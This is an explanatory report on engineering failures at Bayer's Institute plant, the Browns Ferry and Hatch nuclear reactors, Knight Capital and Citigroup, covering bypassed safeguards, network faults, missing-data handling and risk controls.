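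The operating team itself decided to start the unit. Between 2004 and 2007, Bayer had replaced first-line supervisors with self-directed teams, which could call on a technical adviser who worked days. The adviser assigned to methomyl during the upgrade had never worked on the unit, and no adviser was on duty on the night of the explosion. EHS Today, a trade publication, reported that operators had averaged almost 20 hours of overtime a week over the previous three months. The Board couldn't determine whether fatigue had affected any particular decision.

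US law already had rules for this kind of restart. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) Process Safety Management standard requires a company to consider the effect on safety, update the procedures and train the people affected before it changes a hazardous process. The standard also requires a pre-startup safety review. Before hazardous chemicals enter a modified process, the company must confirm that the equipment matches its design, the procedures are adequate and the operators have completed their training. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel programme to protect people outside the plant.

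According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, Bayer's review of the changes was limited and didn't directly involve operators or other specialists. For the residue treater, reviewers completed an eight-page checklist and answered "yes" when asked whether the operating procedures covered the change, although the procedures didn't cover the new controls. The control system review recorded equipment checks as complete when one valve was missing and another was broken. The reviewers answered "no" when asked whether Bayer had arranged enough technical support for the start-up. They named two people to deal with this but set no deadline.

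The checklist covered some of the right items, so an accurate review should have stopped the restart. OSHA had cited Bayer for related problems in 2005, including deficiencies in its hazard analyses. Bayer certified that it had corrected them, but OSHA didn't go back to check. Three weeks before the explosion, an internal Bayer memo listed 48 unresolved items from hazard reviews. After the accident, OSHA found 12 violations of the standard, two of them repeats.

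### How much the new software contributed

Three of the five causes listed by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board concern the control-system project: a poor pre-startup review, poor training, and inadequate checking combined with faulty equipment. These are mostly failures in how Bayer introduced the software. The clearest programming error stopped circulation, but Bayer and the Board both concluded that by then the cooler couldn't have stopped the reaction even at full flow.

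Even if the new controls had worked perfectly and the methomyl had crystallised as usual, the waste would still have contained about 22% methomyl, more than ten times the concentration the relief system could handle. Pumping it into an empty, cold vessel would have been extremely dangerous. The habit of bypassing the interlock was also older than the Siemens system. In its announcement, the Board called the override a principal cause, which seems right if the skipped solvent fill is counted with it.

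The new controls did make both mistakes easier to miss. Unfamiliar settings and poor tuning helped to keep the methomyl dissolved, so operators found the centrifuge empty and concluded that there was no methomyl to worry about. They later gave this as a reason for not taking samples. If they had found crystals as usual, they would have known that the waste was dangerous. The software was only partly to blame, along with the missing solvent valve and the broken cooling valve, and nobody has calculated how much each contributed.

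Better software alone probably wouldn't have prevented the explosion. The Siemens system required a password to bypass a safety interlock, but supervisors' open logins defeated this protection. A recognised engineering standard recommends a safety system separate from the ordinary controls, with bypass switches protected by keys or passwords. The 2005 hazard team had noted that the unit had no such system. A separate system would have been an independent safeguard only if someone outside the start-up crew had to approve each bypass. Bayer would also have had to fix the heater, or operators would still have had a reason to bypass the system at every start-up.

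### The nearby tank and Bayer's response

A tank of methyl isocyanate (MIC), an ingredient of methomyl, stood about 70 feet from the residue treater. A release of MIC killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The tank at Institute held about 13,700 pounds that night. When the residue treater burst, it flew away from the tank, and a shield of steel-rope mesh protected the tank from smaller debris and the heat of the fire. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board calculated that if the treater had struck the shield near the top, the shield's frame might have hit a vent pipe and released MIC.

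Nobody knows whether any MIC escaped from the unit's broken pipes. The unit's MIC detector had malfunctioned in May, and Bayer restarted without repairing it. Bayer's emergency staff didn't know the detector was broken, and took the lack of an alarm as evidence that no MIC had escaped or that the fire was consuming it.

During the investigation, Bayer claimed that many of its documents contained information protected under a maritime security law. The president of Bayer CropScience later conceded to Congress that the company had made this claim partly to prevent a public debate about MIC. In October 2009, Congress barred companies from claiming this protection to avoid embarrassment or to withhold information that doesn't need protection for transport security.

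Bayer never rebuilt the methomyl unit. In August 2009 it pledged to cut its MIC storage at Institute by 80%, and it invested more than $25 million in changes to MIC production. In January 2011, nine days before the Board published its report, Bayer announced it would stop making, storing and using MIC there by mid-2012. It planned to continue making Larvin from purchased methomyl. Eliminating MIC removed the danger from it more reliably than any interlock could, although the Board's chairman said he understood that Bayer had made the decision for business reasons.

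### The settlement and the Board's recommendations

In September 2015 the EPA and the Justice Department announced a $5.6 million settlement with Bayer. According to ISHN's *Bayer CropScience to enhance safeguards at chem facilities in 4 states* (2015), the company agreed to pay a $975,000 penalty, spend about $4.23 million on emergency response and environmental projects around Institute, and spend about $452,000 on safety measures at its chemical facilities. In its complaint, the government alleged that a safety interlock wasn't properly engaged at start-up and that employees hadn't followed safeguards for sampling, temperature and flow. Bayer also agreed to improve inspections and standardise operating procedures at its facilities in West Virginia, Texas, Missouri and Michigan.

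The Board's recommendations addressed bypassing more directly, asking Bayer's US headquarters to require every hazard analysis to examine what would happen if someone deliberately disabled a safeguard. Such an analysis in 2005 would have challenged the assumption that the interlock was always on. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* (2017) lists the recommendation as closed after acceptable action.

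The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also recommended an independent study of the control rooms at Institute, covering screens, fatigue and training. According to the Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, Bayer hired an outside reviewer and reported that it had made all the suggested improvements. The Board closed the recommendation as acceptable in April 2013.

A third proposal was for a local inspection programme, paid for by fees on chemical plants. It was modelled on one in Contra Costa County, California, where county engineers inspect each covered plant every three years. Major accidents and releases at those plants fell from 11 in 2001 to none in 2009. The fall is encouraging, but the programme covered fewer than ten plants and the county compiled the figures itself, so the figures can't show how much of the fall was due to inspections.

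## Two nuclear reactor shutdowns, at Browns Ferry in 2006 and Hatch in 2008

Computer faults at two US nuclear plants had much milder results than the accidents at Bellingham and Institute, because the equipment that shuts a reactor down still worked. Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry plant, in Alabama, shut down on 19 August 2006, and Unit 2 of the Hatch plant, near Baxley, Georgia, shut down on 7 March 2008.

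Both units are boiling-water reactors. Water flows up through the nuclear fuel, some of it boils, and the steam drives a turbine. Recirculation pumps push extra water through the fuel, and operators control the reactor's power partly by changing the pumps' speed. Faster flow raises power because it sweeps steam bubbles out of the fuel, and liquid water sustains the chain reaction better than steam does.

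### How network traffic stopped the pumps at Browns Ferry

Each of the two recirculation pumps at Browns Ferry had a variable frequency drive, which sets a motor's speed by changing the frequency of its electricity supply. The drives' controllers were small computers on the plant's Ethernet network. The same network also connected the controller of the condensate demineralizer, which purifies water on its way back to the reactor.

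The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, described the event in an information notice to reactor operators. On a basic network, as the NRC (2007) explains, devices broadcast packets of data to all the others, and every device has to spend time reading each packet, even one meant for a different device. If packets arrive at a rate $\lambda$ and a controller needs time $\tau$ to read one, the share of its time that goes on reading is

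$$\rho = \lambda\,\tau$$

As $\rho$ approaches 1, the controller has almost no time left for its pump. The network at Browns Ferry could carry 10 megabits per second, or about 14,880 of the smallest Ethernet packets. At that rate, a controller that took 67 microseconds to read a packet would do almost nothing else. These figures are illustrative, but plant staff tested the real controllers and found that they failed at traffic levels the existing network could carry.

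Both pumps stopped, and plant procedures required the operators to scram the reactor by hand. A boiling-water reactor can become unstable at high power and low flow. Extra steam in the fuel lowers the power, which reduces the steam, and the power rises again. Because steam bubbles take time to travel up the fuel, each correction arrives late, and the swings can grow. Plants generally may not run at high power and low flow on purpose. According to the NRC, even the sudden loss of one pump could cause the same problem.

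In a July 2007 reply to a letter from Congress, the NRC (2007) said the reactor was at 40% power when the operators shut it down. Power had probably dropped to that level after the pumps stopped, since slower flow leaves more steam in the fuel.

### Where the traffic came from

Nobody established the source of the traffic. The demineralizer's controller failed at the same time as the pump controllers, so it was an obvious possible source. Engineers in other industries had seen a device with a memory fault transmit continually until the rest of the network locked up. The Register (2007) reported that the demineralizer's controller appeared to have caused the excessive network traffic.

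The NRC was more careful, reporting that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the public power company that runs Browns Ferry, couldn't determine whether that controller had produced the traffic or whether traffic from somewhere else had disabled all the controllers. The controller's manufacturer thought the failure was probably a symptom of the traffic. The manufacturer had an interest in that answer, but it also knew the product best, and the NRC didn't contradict it.

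TVA's spokesman, quoted in The Register, said the plant's network was not connected to the network outside the plant. It served a very large number of devices, and he said it appeared to have had more information than it could handle. If he was right about the connection, a remote attack from the internet is unlikely.

TVA could fix the weakness without knowing the source. Before restarting Unit 3, it disconnected that unit's pump controllers from the network, and it also disconnected Unit 2's. It then developed a firewall that limits the connections and traffic reaching vulnerable devices, and installed one on each unit's pump and demineralizer controllers.

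The evidence is better for Browns Ferry than for Bellingham, where engineers never managed to reproduce the slowdown. TVA's staff could make the pump controllers fail on purpose, so the vulnerability is well established even though the trigger isn't. The fault was latent, meaning the controllers worked until the network became busy enough. The NRC's list of usual contributors to such failures includes incompatible new devices, unplanned network growth, and neglect of the conditions older devices need, but the agency didn't attribute the Browns Ferry shutdown to any one of these.

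### An office computer at Hatch

The shutdown at Hatch began with an ordinary software update. Krebs (2008) reported in the Washington Post article *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* that an engineer from Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology, had updated a computer on the business network. This computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems. The new software synchronised data between the two machines, so when the updated computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system. Safety systems misread the missing data as a drop in the water that cools the fuel, and shut the reactor down for 48 hours.

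The plant's own notification, in the NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), differs on the last step. According to the notification, the plant actually lost its feedwater, the water that replaces what leaves the reactor as steam. The reactor was at full power when it scrammed at 2:46 p.m.

| Water level, relative to the instruments' zero | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 inches above | The protection system scrams the reactor. |
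| 35 inches below | Two backup cooling systems start automatically. |
| About 60 inches below | The water reaches its lowest level and begins to recover. |
| About 150 inches below | The top of the fuel, which stayed under about 90 inches of water. |

The notification describes a real drop in water level and a correct response to it, whereas the shutdown would have been a false alarm if the safety systems had misread missing data. The two accounts fit together if the reset misled the ordinary controls that keep feedwater flowing, for example by making them close a valve or stop a pump, and the protection system then reacted to the real loss of water. This explanation is an inference. The plant notified the NRC about two and a half hours after the scram, while engineers were still investigating why the feedwater had stopped. Krebs attributes his version to a report filed with the NRC, presumably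 a later and fuller one.

The Hatch shutdown is therefore good evidence that restarting an office computer can disturb a reactor, but weaker evidence that a reactor's protection system treated missing data as low water, though people often cite it as an example of this.

### Zero, missing and stale readings

Whichever equipment misread the data at Hatch, the design problem is the same. A water level of zero means the tank is empty, a missing reading means the level is unknown, and a stale reading may no longer be correct. If a program stores all three as plain numbers, the next program can't tell them apart and may open or close a valve in response to missing data.

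Engineers solved part of this problem long before digital networks. Many industrial sensors send their readings as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, with 4 standing for zero. For a tank whose full level is $L_{\max}$, the controller computes

$$L = L_{\max}\,\frac{I - 4}{16}$$

where $I$ is the current in milliamps. An empty tank gives 4 milliamps. A broken wire gives none, and the formula returns minus 25% of a full tank, which is impossible, so the controller can recognise the fault. This protection disappears if software replaces a lost signal with an ordinary zero and passes it on.

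A digital system can restore the distinction by sending two more items with each number: a flag for whether the sensor was working, and the time of the measurement. The receiving program uses the number only if the flag is good and

$$t_{\text{now}} - t_{\text{measured}} \le \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the greatest age the process can tolerate. For Olympic's pipeline, $\Delta$ needed to be well under a minute, because the pressure surge took only about that long.

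Engineers must also decide what the program should do when it has no usable reading. A protection system usually treats a missing reading as a sign of danger and acts. This is safer for the fuel, but one broken sensor could then shut down a healthy reactor, so designers install several sensors and require more than one to agree. An ordinary controller should instead leave its valve where it is, sound an alarm and hand over to an operator. It can reuse the last reading for a few seconds, but after that the reading is out of date. Programs that read data files need similar checks, as the malformed files at CrowdStrike in 2024 and Cloudflare in 2025 showed.

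### The two-way link and its repair

A good check on the data would have limited the damage at Hatch, but the office computer shouldn't have been able to change the control system's data at all. Because it could, it was in practice part of the plant, and a routine restart was a change to plant equipment, though nobody treated it as one. The failure is a clear example of a mismatched update, because the problem lay in how the two machines worked together. If the engineer had tested the new software on an isolated office computer, the restart would have looked normal.

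Southern's spokeswoman told Krebs that company technicians knew some machines on the two networks could communicate in both directions, but the engineer who installed the update didn't know it would synchronise them. The company had found the link while looking for security weaknesses and hadn't yet corrected it. Bayer similarly had a list of unresolved hazards when it restarted its pesticide unit.

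Engineers at Hatch physically removed all network connections between the affected servers. This repair is reliable, but office staff then need another way to get the data. A common alternative is a one-way link, in which the plant's end of a fibre-optic cable has a transmitter but no receiver. Office staff can read the plant's data, but no software on their side can change it. The update at Hatch couldn't have synchronised the two machines across such a link, and the engineer would probably have discovered this during installation.

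Krebs reported that in May 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that TVA had also linked its internet-connected office network to systems that control power production. The finding concerned TVA as a whole, so it doesn't necessarily contradict what the company's spokesman had said about Browns Ferry.

The NRC was already preparing a cybersecurity rule, which it adopted in 2009. As the NRC summarises the rule, plants must protect computers and networks that perform safety, security and emergency functions, and any support systems whose compromise would harm those functions. Each operating plant had to submit a plan for approval. The rule addresses attacks rather than accidents, but a barrier that stops an intruder will usually also stop an unintended reset, so the rule would probably have helped at Hatch. It would have helped less at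 Browns Ferry, because the trouble there apparently began inside the plant's own network.

### Another data storm, at Hatch in 2026

A fault inside a plant network shut down Hatch's other reactor, Unit 1, on 23 April 2026. *When digital communications became safety-critical*, by control-system security consultant Joe Weiss and Iadonisi, describes the event and cites an NRC inspection report from July.

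About 40 minutes before the shutdown, staff replaced a failed switch, the device that passes packets between computers, in the turbine's control network. Networks often contain spare paths in case a cable breaks. A standard protocol keeps the spare path closed until it is needed, but the replacement switch had that protocol turned off. This left a loop in which broadcast packets could circulate and multiply.

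The resulting traffic overwhelmed communications with the turbine's controllers, and the valves that admit steam to the turbine began to close. Steam backed up and the reactor's pressure rose. The operators didn't notice in time to step in because their turbine displays were slow or frozen. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for April 24, 2026* (2026) records that the reactor shut down automatically on high pressure at 2:08 p.m., after the valves had closed over about a minute for a reason then unknown.

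Properly testing the replacement switch would probably have prevented this. Removing the office link in 2008 could not have, because the fault began in the turbine's own network. According to Weiss and Iadonisi, the NRC's inspection report indicates that staff hadn't adequately tested the switch's configuration. They add that they found no guidance from the federal cybersecurity agency on testing such switches under operating conditions, and that the main industry standards don't include a method either. They want plants to monitor critical measurements over a path separate from the control network, so that operators can still see the pressure when their usual screens freeze.

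Their list of earlier network failures includes the Bellingham rupture, which they attribute to a broadcast storm. The evidence doesn't establish that, because the NTSB never identified the mechanism behind Olympic's slowdown.

### Failures of control, successes of protection

In all three events, the ordinary controls failed and the reactor shut down safely. At Hatch in 2008, every control rod went in, the relief valves stayed closed and the backup cooling restored the water level. Southern's spokeswoman said that the emergency systems had performed as designed and that the plant was never in danger. The NRC notification largely supports her account, with the one exception that the flow from the larger backup system oscillated until operators controlled it by hand.

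Weiss agreed that the plant had done what it was designed to do, but told Krebs that every shutdown, especially an automatic one, challenges the safety systems, and something could always go wrong. The NRC similarly said that the failure at Browns Ferry had "unnecessarily challenged the plant safety systems" and left the reactor in a potentially unstable condition.

Both readings are correct, and a simple product shows how they fit together:

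$$f_{\text{accident}} = f_{\text{demand}} \times p$$

Here $f_{\text{demand}}$ is how often a fault forces the protection to act, and $p$ is the probability that the protection then fails. If network faults double the number of shutdowns, they double the risk of an accident, even though nearly every shutdown still goes well. Three successes are very weak evidence that $p$ is small. Confidence in reactor protection has to come from its design, regular testing and a much larger number of other shutdowns.

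Weiss estimated that a plant's owner spends about $1 million a day on replacement power during a shutdown, so the 48-hour shutdown at Hatch would have cost about $2 million.

The three events didn't rely on the same protection. At Browns Ferry, operators noticed the problem and scrammed the reactor themselves. At Hatch in 2026, the operators' displays had frozen and the automatic system acted without them, so an independent stop was essential. If the protection system had needed the same network as the turbine controls, one data storm could have both raised the pressure and prevented the scram. The product above would then badly understate the risk, because it is valid only if the ordinary fault has no effect on $p$.

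### Common-cause failure and the demand for diverse backups

Nuclear plants rely heavily on duplicate equipment, and duplicates are much less useful when one cause can disable them all. At Browns Ferry, heavy traffic on the shared network stopped both pump controllers at once. The traffic may also have disabled the demineralizer's controller, which was a redundant pair.

Engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. Suppose each of two identical channels fails with probability $p_c$ when the plant needs it, and a fraction $\beta$ of those failures comes from a cause that disables both. The probability of losing both channels is then approximately

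$$P \approx \big[(1-\beta)\,p_c\big]^2 + \beta\,p_c$$

In an invented example where $p_c = 0.001$, two fully independent channels would both fail about once in a million demands. If $\beta$ is only 5%, they would fail together about once in 20,000. A third identical channel hardly helps, because it shrinks only the first term. Real software makes the problem worse, because identical programs that receive the same unusual input will usually make the same mistake at the same moment. Nobody can reliably measure $\beta$ for a fault that hasn't yet appeared.

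Regulators therefore ask for diversity, meaning a backup that works differently from the main system. It might use other software, older analogue electronics or a different physical measurement. For example, a second system that trips on high pressure can respond to some accidents in which the first measures the water level incorrectly.

The NRC has had a policy on digital common-cause failure since 1993. Under that policy, designers had to assume that a software fault could disable every copy of a digital safety system during each of the accidents the plant must withstand. If that would disable a safety function, the plant needed a backup that was unlikely to share the fault. The backup could be ordinary equipment of sufficient quality, and designers could base the analysis on realistic rather than worst-case conditions. The control room also needed displays and manual controls that didn't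 depend on the same computers.

In 2023, the NRC's commissioners gave companies the option of using risk analysis to show that a particular common-cause failure adds too little risk to justify a diverse automatic backup. They still require designers to look for such failures and deal with them.

The nuclear industry had long argued that the older requirements delayed safer equipment. A second, different system costs money to design, license and maintain. It also adds parts that can fail or shut the reactor down by mistake, and makes it harder to predict whether the NRC will approve an upgrade. Plant owners may then keep ageing analogue controls, although a digital replacement could detect its own faults and keep working after a component fails. Competition from cheap gas also hindered upgrades by leaving plants short of money, as did many engineers' comfort with the old equipment.

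The industry's argument is reasonable where the old equipment is wearing out and the new system keeps its channels separate, but weaker where an upgrade puts previously separate equipment on one network. An analogue pump controller with its own wiring can fail in many ways, but excess network traffic from a purifier elsewhere in the plant can't stop it.

The shutdowns suggest that a review limited to safety systems can miss network faults that trigger those systems. The turbine switch at Hatch wasn't part of the reactor's protection, yet replacing it led to a scram within the hour. The shutdowns don't settle the dispute, though, because the network faults disabled ordinary plant equipment and the diversity policy is mainly about safety systems.

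## Knight Capital in 2012 and the new trading code missing from one server

When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the program that sent orders to the stock exchanges for Knight Capital, a large US brokerage, began to trade out of control. Knight's staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight had no independent system for stopping the program, unlike the Browns Ferry and Hatch nuclear plants, where separate equipment could shut the reactor down when the ordinary controls failed.

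The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, published its findings 14 months later in a settlement with the firm. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had copied new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 and accidentally broken in 2005. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

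### How the router split an order

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, alone accounted for at least 1%. SMARS received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's trading system and split them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges.

A counter tells a router when to stop. Suppose a customer wants to buy $Q$ shares, and the $i$-th trade buys $x_i$ of them. After $n$ trades, the number still to buy is

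$$R_n = Q - \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

For an order of 1,000 shares in lots of 100, $R_n$ falls to 900 after the first trade, 800 after the second and zero after the tenth. The router should then stop after sending ten child orders.

Now suppose the counter's total no longer reaches the code that sends child orders. That code always uses zero as the sum, so $R_n$ is always 1,000. After the tenth trade it sends an eleventh order, and after 100 trades it has bought 10,000 shares. Each child order still looks normal, so a check on the size of individual orders would let them all through, and only a check on the total would detect the error.

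### Old code, a moved counter and a reused flag

Until 2003, Knight used a function in the router called Power Peg. When Knight stopped using the function, it left the code on its servers, where other parts of the program could still call and run it.

Power Peg originally had a working counter. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code to use it in another application, which disabled it for Power Peg. Nobody retested Power Peg, so for seven years Knight didn't discover that the function would send child orders without end if anything called it.

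In 2012, Knight prepared the router for the New York Stock Exchange's Retail Liquidity Program, which let individual investors' orders trade against hidden offers that beat the best public price by at least a tenth of a cent per share. The new code needed a flag, a yes-or-no setting that controls which function the router runs. Knight reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. It planned to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that "yes" would run the new code.

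Brokers had little time between the programme's approval and its launch. The exchange had applied in October 2011, and several commenters asked for more time to study the effects on the market. The SEC opened proceedings in February 2012 on whether to reject the plan (SEC, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; NYSE Amex LLC*, 2012), and approved it on 3 July. The exchange's parent company, NYSE Euronext, then announced that it expected to start the programme on 1 August, 29 days after the approval.

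The proposal had been public since November, so Knight could have prepared much of its code earlier, but it couldn't be sure the programme would go ahead. The short schedule may have contributed to the mistakes that followed, though the SEC didn't blame the schedule in its findings.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time on successive days. One technician did not install it on the eighth server. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

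The installation resembled a staged rollout but gave little of the same protection, because the exchange's programme hadn't started and presumably no real orders had the flag set to "yes" until 1 August. The first servers could therefore run for days without showing whether the new code worked or whether every server had it.

A new flag would probably have been safer than a reused one, because the eighth server would have had no instructions for it and would probably have rejected those orders or treated them as ordinary ones. Because the update was mismatched, a "yes" in the reused flag had a different meaning on the eighth server than on the other seven.

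### Forty-five minutes of trading

On 1 August, the seven updated servers processed the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to the router, which kept trading.

In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million executions (completed trades) for over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. The SEC (2013) refers to 4 million orders in its press release, but in its detailed findings it counts executions and says only that the router sent "millions" of child orders.

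The average execution was for about 99 shares, close to the size in the invented example. Each parent order led to an average of about 19,000 executions and 1.9 million shares. A customer who wanted 1,000 shares would have needed only ten executions. Across all the orders, the router averaged almost 1,500 executions a second.

The surplus trades left Knight itself with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks. In 74 others, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy later at whatever the price was then.

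The loss probably came mainly from price movements that Knight itself had helped to cause, since a general rise or fall in the market would have had largely offsetting effects on the two positions. Buying in bulk pushes a price up and selling in bulk pushes it down, so Knight bought at high prices, sold at low ones, and then had to reverse the trades. The loss was about 7% of the combined value of the positions.

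In 75 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20% of all trading and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of those stocks, they made up more than half of all trading, and the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other investors got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones.

### Why nothing stopped the router

Knight had a warning before the market opened. Some orders for the new programme were for early trading, and between 8:01 and 9:30 a.m. they caused an internal system to send 97 automatic emails to a group of staff. The emails named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". That would have been a strong clue to anyone who recognised the name, since Knight hadn't used Power Peg for nine years. But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

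Most of Knight's checks ran before orders reached the router. Its customer interface and order-management system both checked for mistaken orders, but the router created the mistaken orders on 1 August after those checks. The router's one relevant control limited how far an order's price could stray from the market price. It didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened for the opening auction, which included all 212 parent orders.

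The surplus trades went into an account for trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account but hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. The router's unwanted positions eventually grew to more than 3,000 times the limit.

If the positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so the router would have passed a connected limit of $2 million in less than a second. A limit of $100 million would have stopped it after about 40 seconds, and at the same 7% rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $7 million.

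Knight relied instead on people watching a monitoring screen. Senior staff saw a large position building in the account soon after the opening, but the account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the trades behind the position came from. The screen didn't display the limits, so viewers had to know them already. It also gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. One of Knight's trading groups had some strategies that shut down automatically when they passed set profit-and-loss limits, but the firm hadn't built a similar stop for the router.

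An earlier loss could have prompted a wider review. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend exercise, and one trading desk mistakenly kept using it on Monday morning, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its checklist and changed the controls on that system, but didn't ask whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### The rollback that made matters worse

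Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, and nobody had told technicians when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it.

This was an understandable guess, because the trouble had started on the first day the new code was in use. But those seven servers had been working properly. Uninstalling the new code left them with Power Peg, while orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes".

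| | Seven updated servers | Eighth server |
|---|---|---|
| At the opening | Run the new code and stop when the order is complete | Runs Power Peg and doesn't stop |
| After the rollback | Run Power Peg and don't stop | Runs Power Peg and doesn't stop |

If the servers shared the work equally, one in eight flagged orders went to faulty code before the rollback, and all of them did afterward. The SEC doesn't give the time of the rollback or estimate how much it added to the loss.

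The old version had been safe in July because no orders were using the flag. To restore that state, Knight would also have had to stop accepting orders for the new programme. Disconnecting the router would have been simpler and wouldn't have required anyone to understand the fault first. But it would have interrupted service to customers, which may be one reason firms need to decide in advance when to do it.

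### The penalty and the rules

The SEC fined Knight $12 million, about 2.6% of what the firm had lost. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls. By then Knight had merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

The SEC's case against Knight was its first under the market access rule, which it adopted in 2010. The rule covers brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. These brokers must have controls that block mistaken or duplicate orders and orders that exceed a preset limit on the firm's total exposure. They must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

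Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect in July 2011 and concluded that it complied. The review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market abuse unit, said brokers should ask what would happen if each component failed and "what safety nets are in place". The law firm WilmerHale gave other brokers similar advice in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, including halting a system when it behaves abnormally.

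Exchanges also had serious failures, and the SEC's findings on Knight cite three enforcement cases against exchanges between 2011 and 2013. In 2014, the SEC adopted a separate rule, Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, for exchanges, clearing agencies and some large trading venues. It requires them to test and review important systems and report serious failures to the SEC. The rule doesn't cover ordinary brokers, so it probably wouldn't have applied to Knight's router.

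### Which mistake mattered most

In *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* (2013), the finance professor J. R. Varma considers the untested change in 2005 the biggest failure and the lack of a second check in 2012 perhaps the least serious. Most short accounts of the case focus instead on the missed server. Varma thinks a firm should disable unused code in the source or keep testing it for as long as it stays in the system.

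With a working counter, Power Peg would have stopped when each order was complete. It would still have been the wrong function to run, but forgetting one server would have been a minor error. However, checking the eight servers again in July 2012 would have taken much less work than testing unused code for years. The SEC says that either a double-check in 2012 or a retest in 2005 could have exposed the problem. Deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have been the most thorough solution, because the flag would then have had nothing to switch on.

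Varma also suggests that the SEC found it awkward to fine a firm $12 million over one uncopied file and so added a long list of other failings. He points out that the two older decisions predated the market access rule. That is correct, but the old code was still on the servers when the rule took effect, and a proper review in 2011 should have considered it.

His most interesting objection is to the checks that the SEC wanted in the router. He argues that code that receives its input only from other code doesn't normally repeat the checks that the other code has made. For example, once a program has verified a customer's password at log-in, its later routines don't each verify it again.

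The password analogy doesn't fit the router well, because a password that was correct at log-in is still correct a moment later, while the router turned one order into thousands that no earlier check had covered. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. In the 1,000-share example, this would have found a problem at the eleventh child order. The check would work best in a separate program, since one inside Power Peg could have lost its data in 2005 along with the counter.

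### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error in 2022

A trading error at Citigroup's London business ten years later is a partial test of whether such controls had improved. On 2 May 2022, a trader trying to sell $58 million of European shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The cause was a typing mistake rather than faulty software as at Knight, but both firms needed controls that would stop a huge unwanted order before it reached the market.

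Two regulators fined the bank in May 2024: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct in UK markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks. According to *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design*, by the law firm Linklaters, the FCA concentrated on this one trade while the PRA examined a series of control problems.

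According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader could enter either the value of a basket of shares or a quantity of units in a share index. The trader mistakenly typed 58 million into the quantity field, and each unit was worth more than $7,600.

The trader then checked a field that should have shown the basket's value. The price feed for that field was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58 million, which looked about right to the trader. As in the nuclear cases, the danger came from treating a missing reading as an ordinary number.

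A pop-up then displayed 711 warnings in a single list, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which traders couldn't override, but most were soft blocks, and the trader overrode all of these with one click. A final box showed the remaining value of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The FCA records what happened to the 349 share orders in the basket:

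| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader creates the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stop part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system refuses some orders because of missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspend orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remain free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trader cancelled everything about 14 minutes after trading began. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, which was 0.3% of the mistaken basket but 24 times what the trader had intended to sell. The bank lost $48 million, about a tenth of Knight's loss. A European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes of the start, although the FCA says only that the fall coincided with the trade.

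Citigroup's automatic controls did much more than Knight's. Hard blocks stopped more than half the basket before any trading, and later controls suspended most of the rest. Even so, $189 billion entered the execution system, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

Citigroup's loss was probably smaller than Knight's largely because its orders went out slowly. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads an order over the day in line with the usual pattern of trading, so it sent only small pieces at first. Knight's router had nothing to slow its orders in this way. If the trader had chosen a faster method, Citigroup's controls might have allowed far more selling.

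The most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, nine months after Knight's failure, but the bank never extended it to London. By 2022 the New York limit was $4 billion. London had only a soft block at $100 million, which produced a warning that the system couldn't determine the basket's value because market data was missing. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), that warning was at the bottom of a list of 711 warnings.

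The FCA concluded that a hard block on the basket would have prevented the incident. This seems right if the block stopped any basket it couldn't value instead of letting it through. Another hard block in London already stopped orders sent straight to exchanges if they were larger than 95% of a stock's average daily trading, but it didn't cover orders that went through the algorithms. The FCA found that applying this limit there would also have stopped the whole basket.

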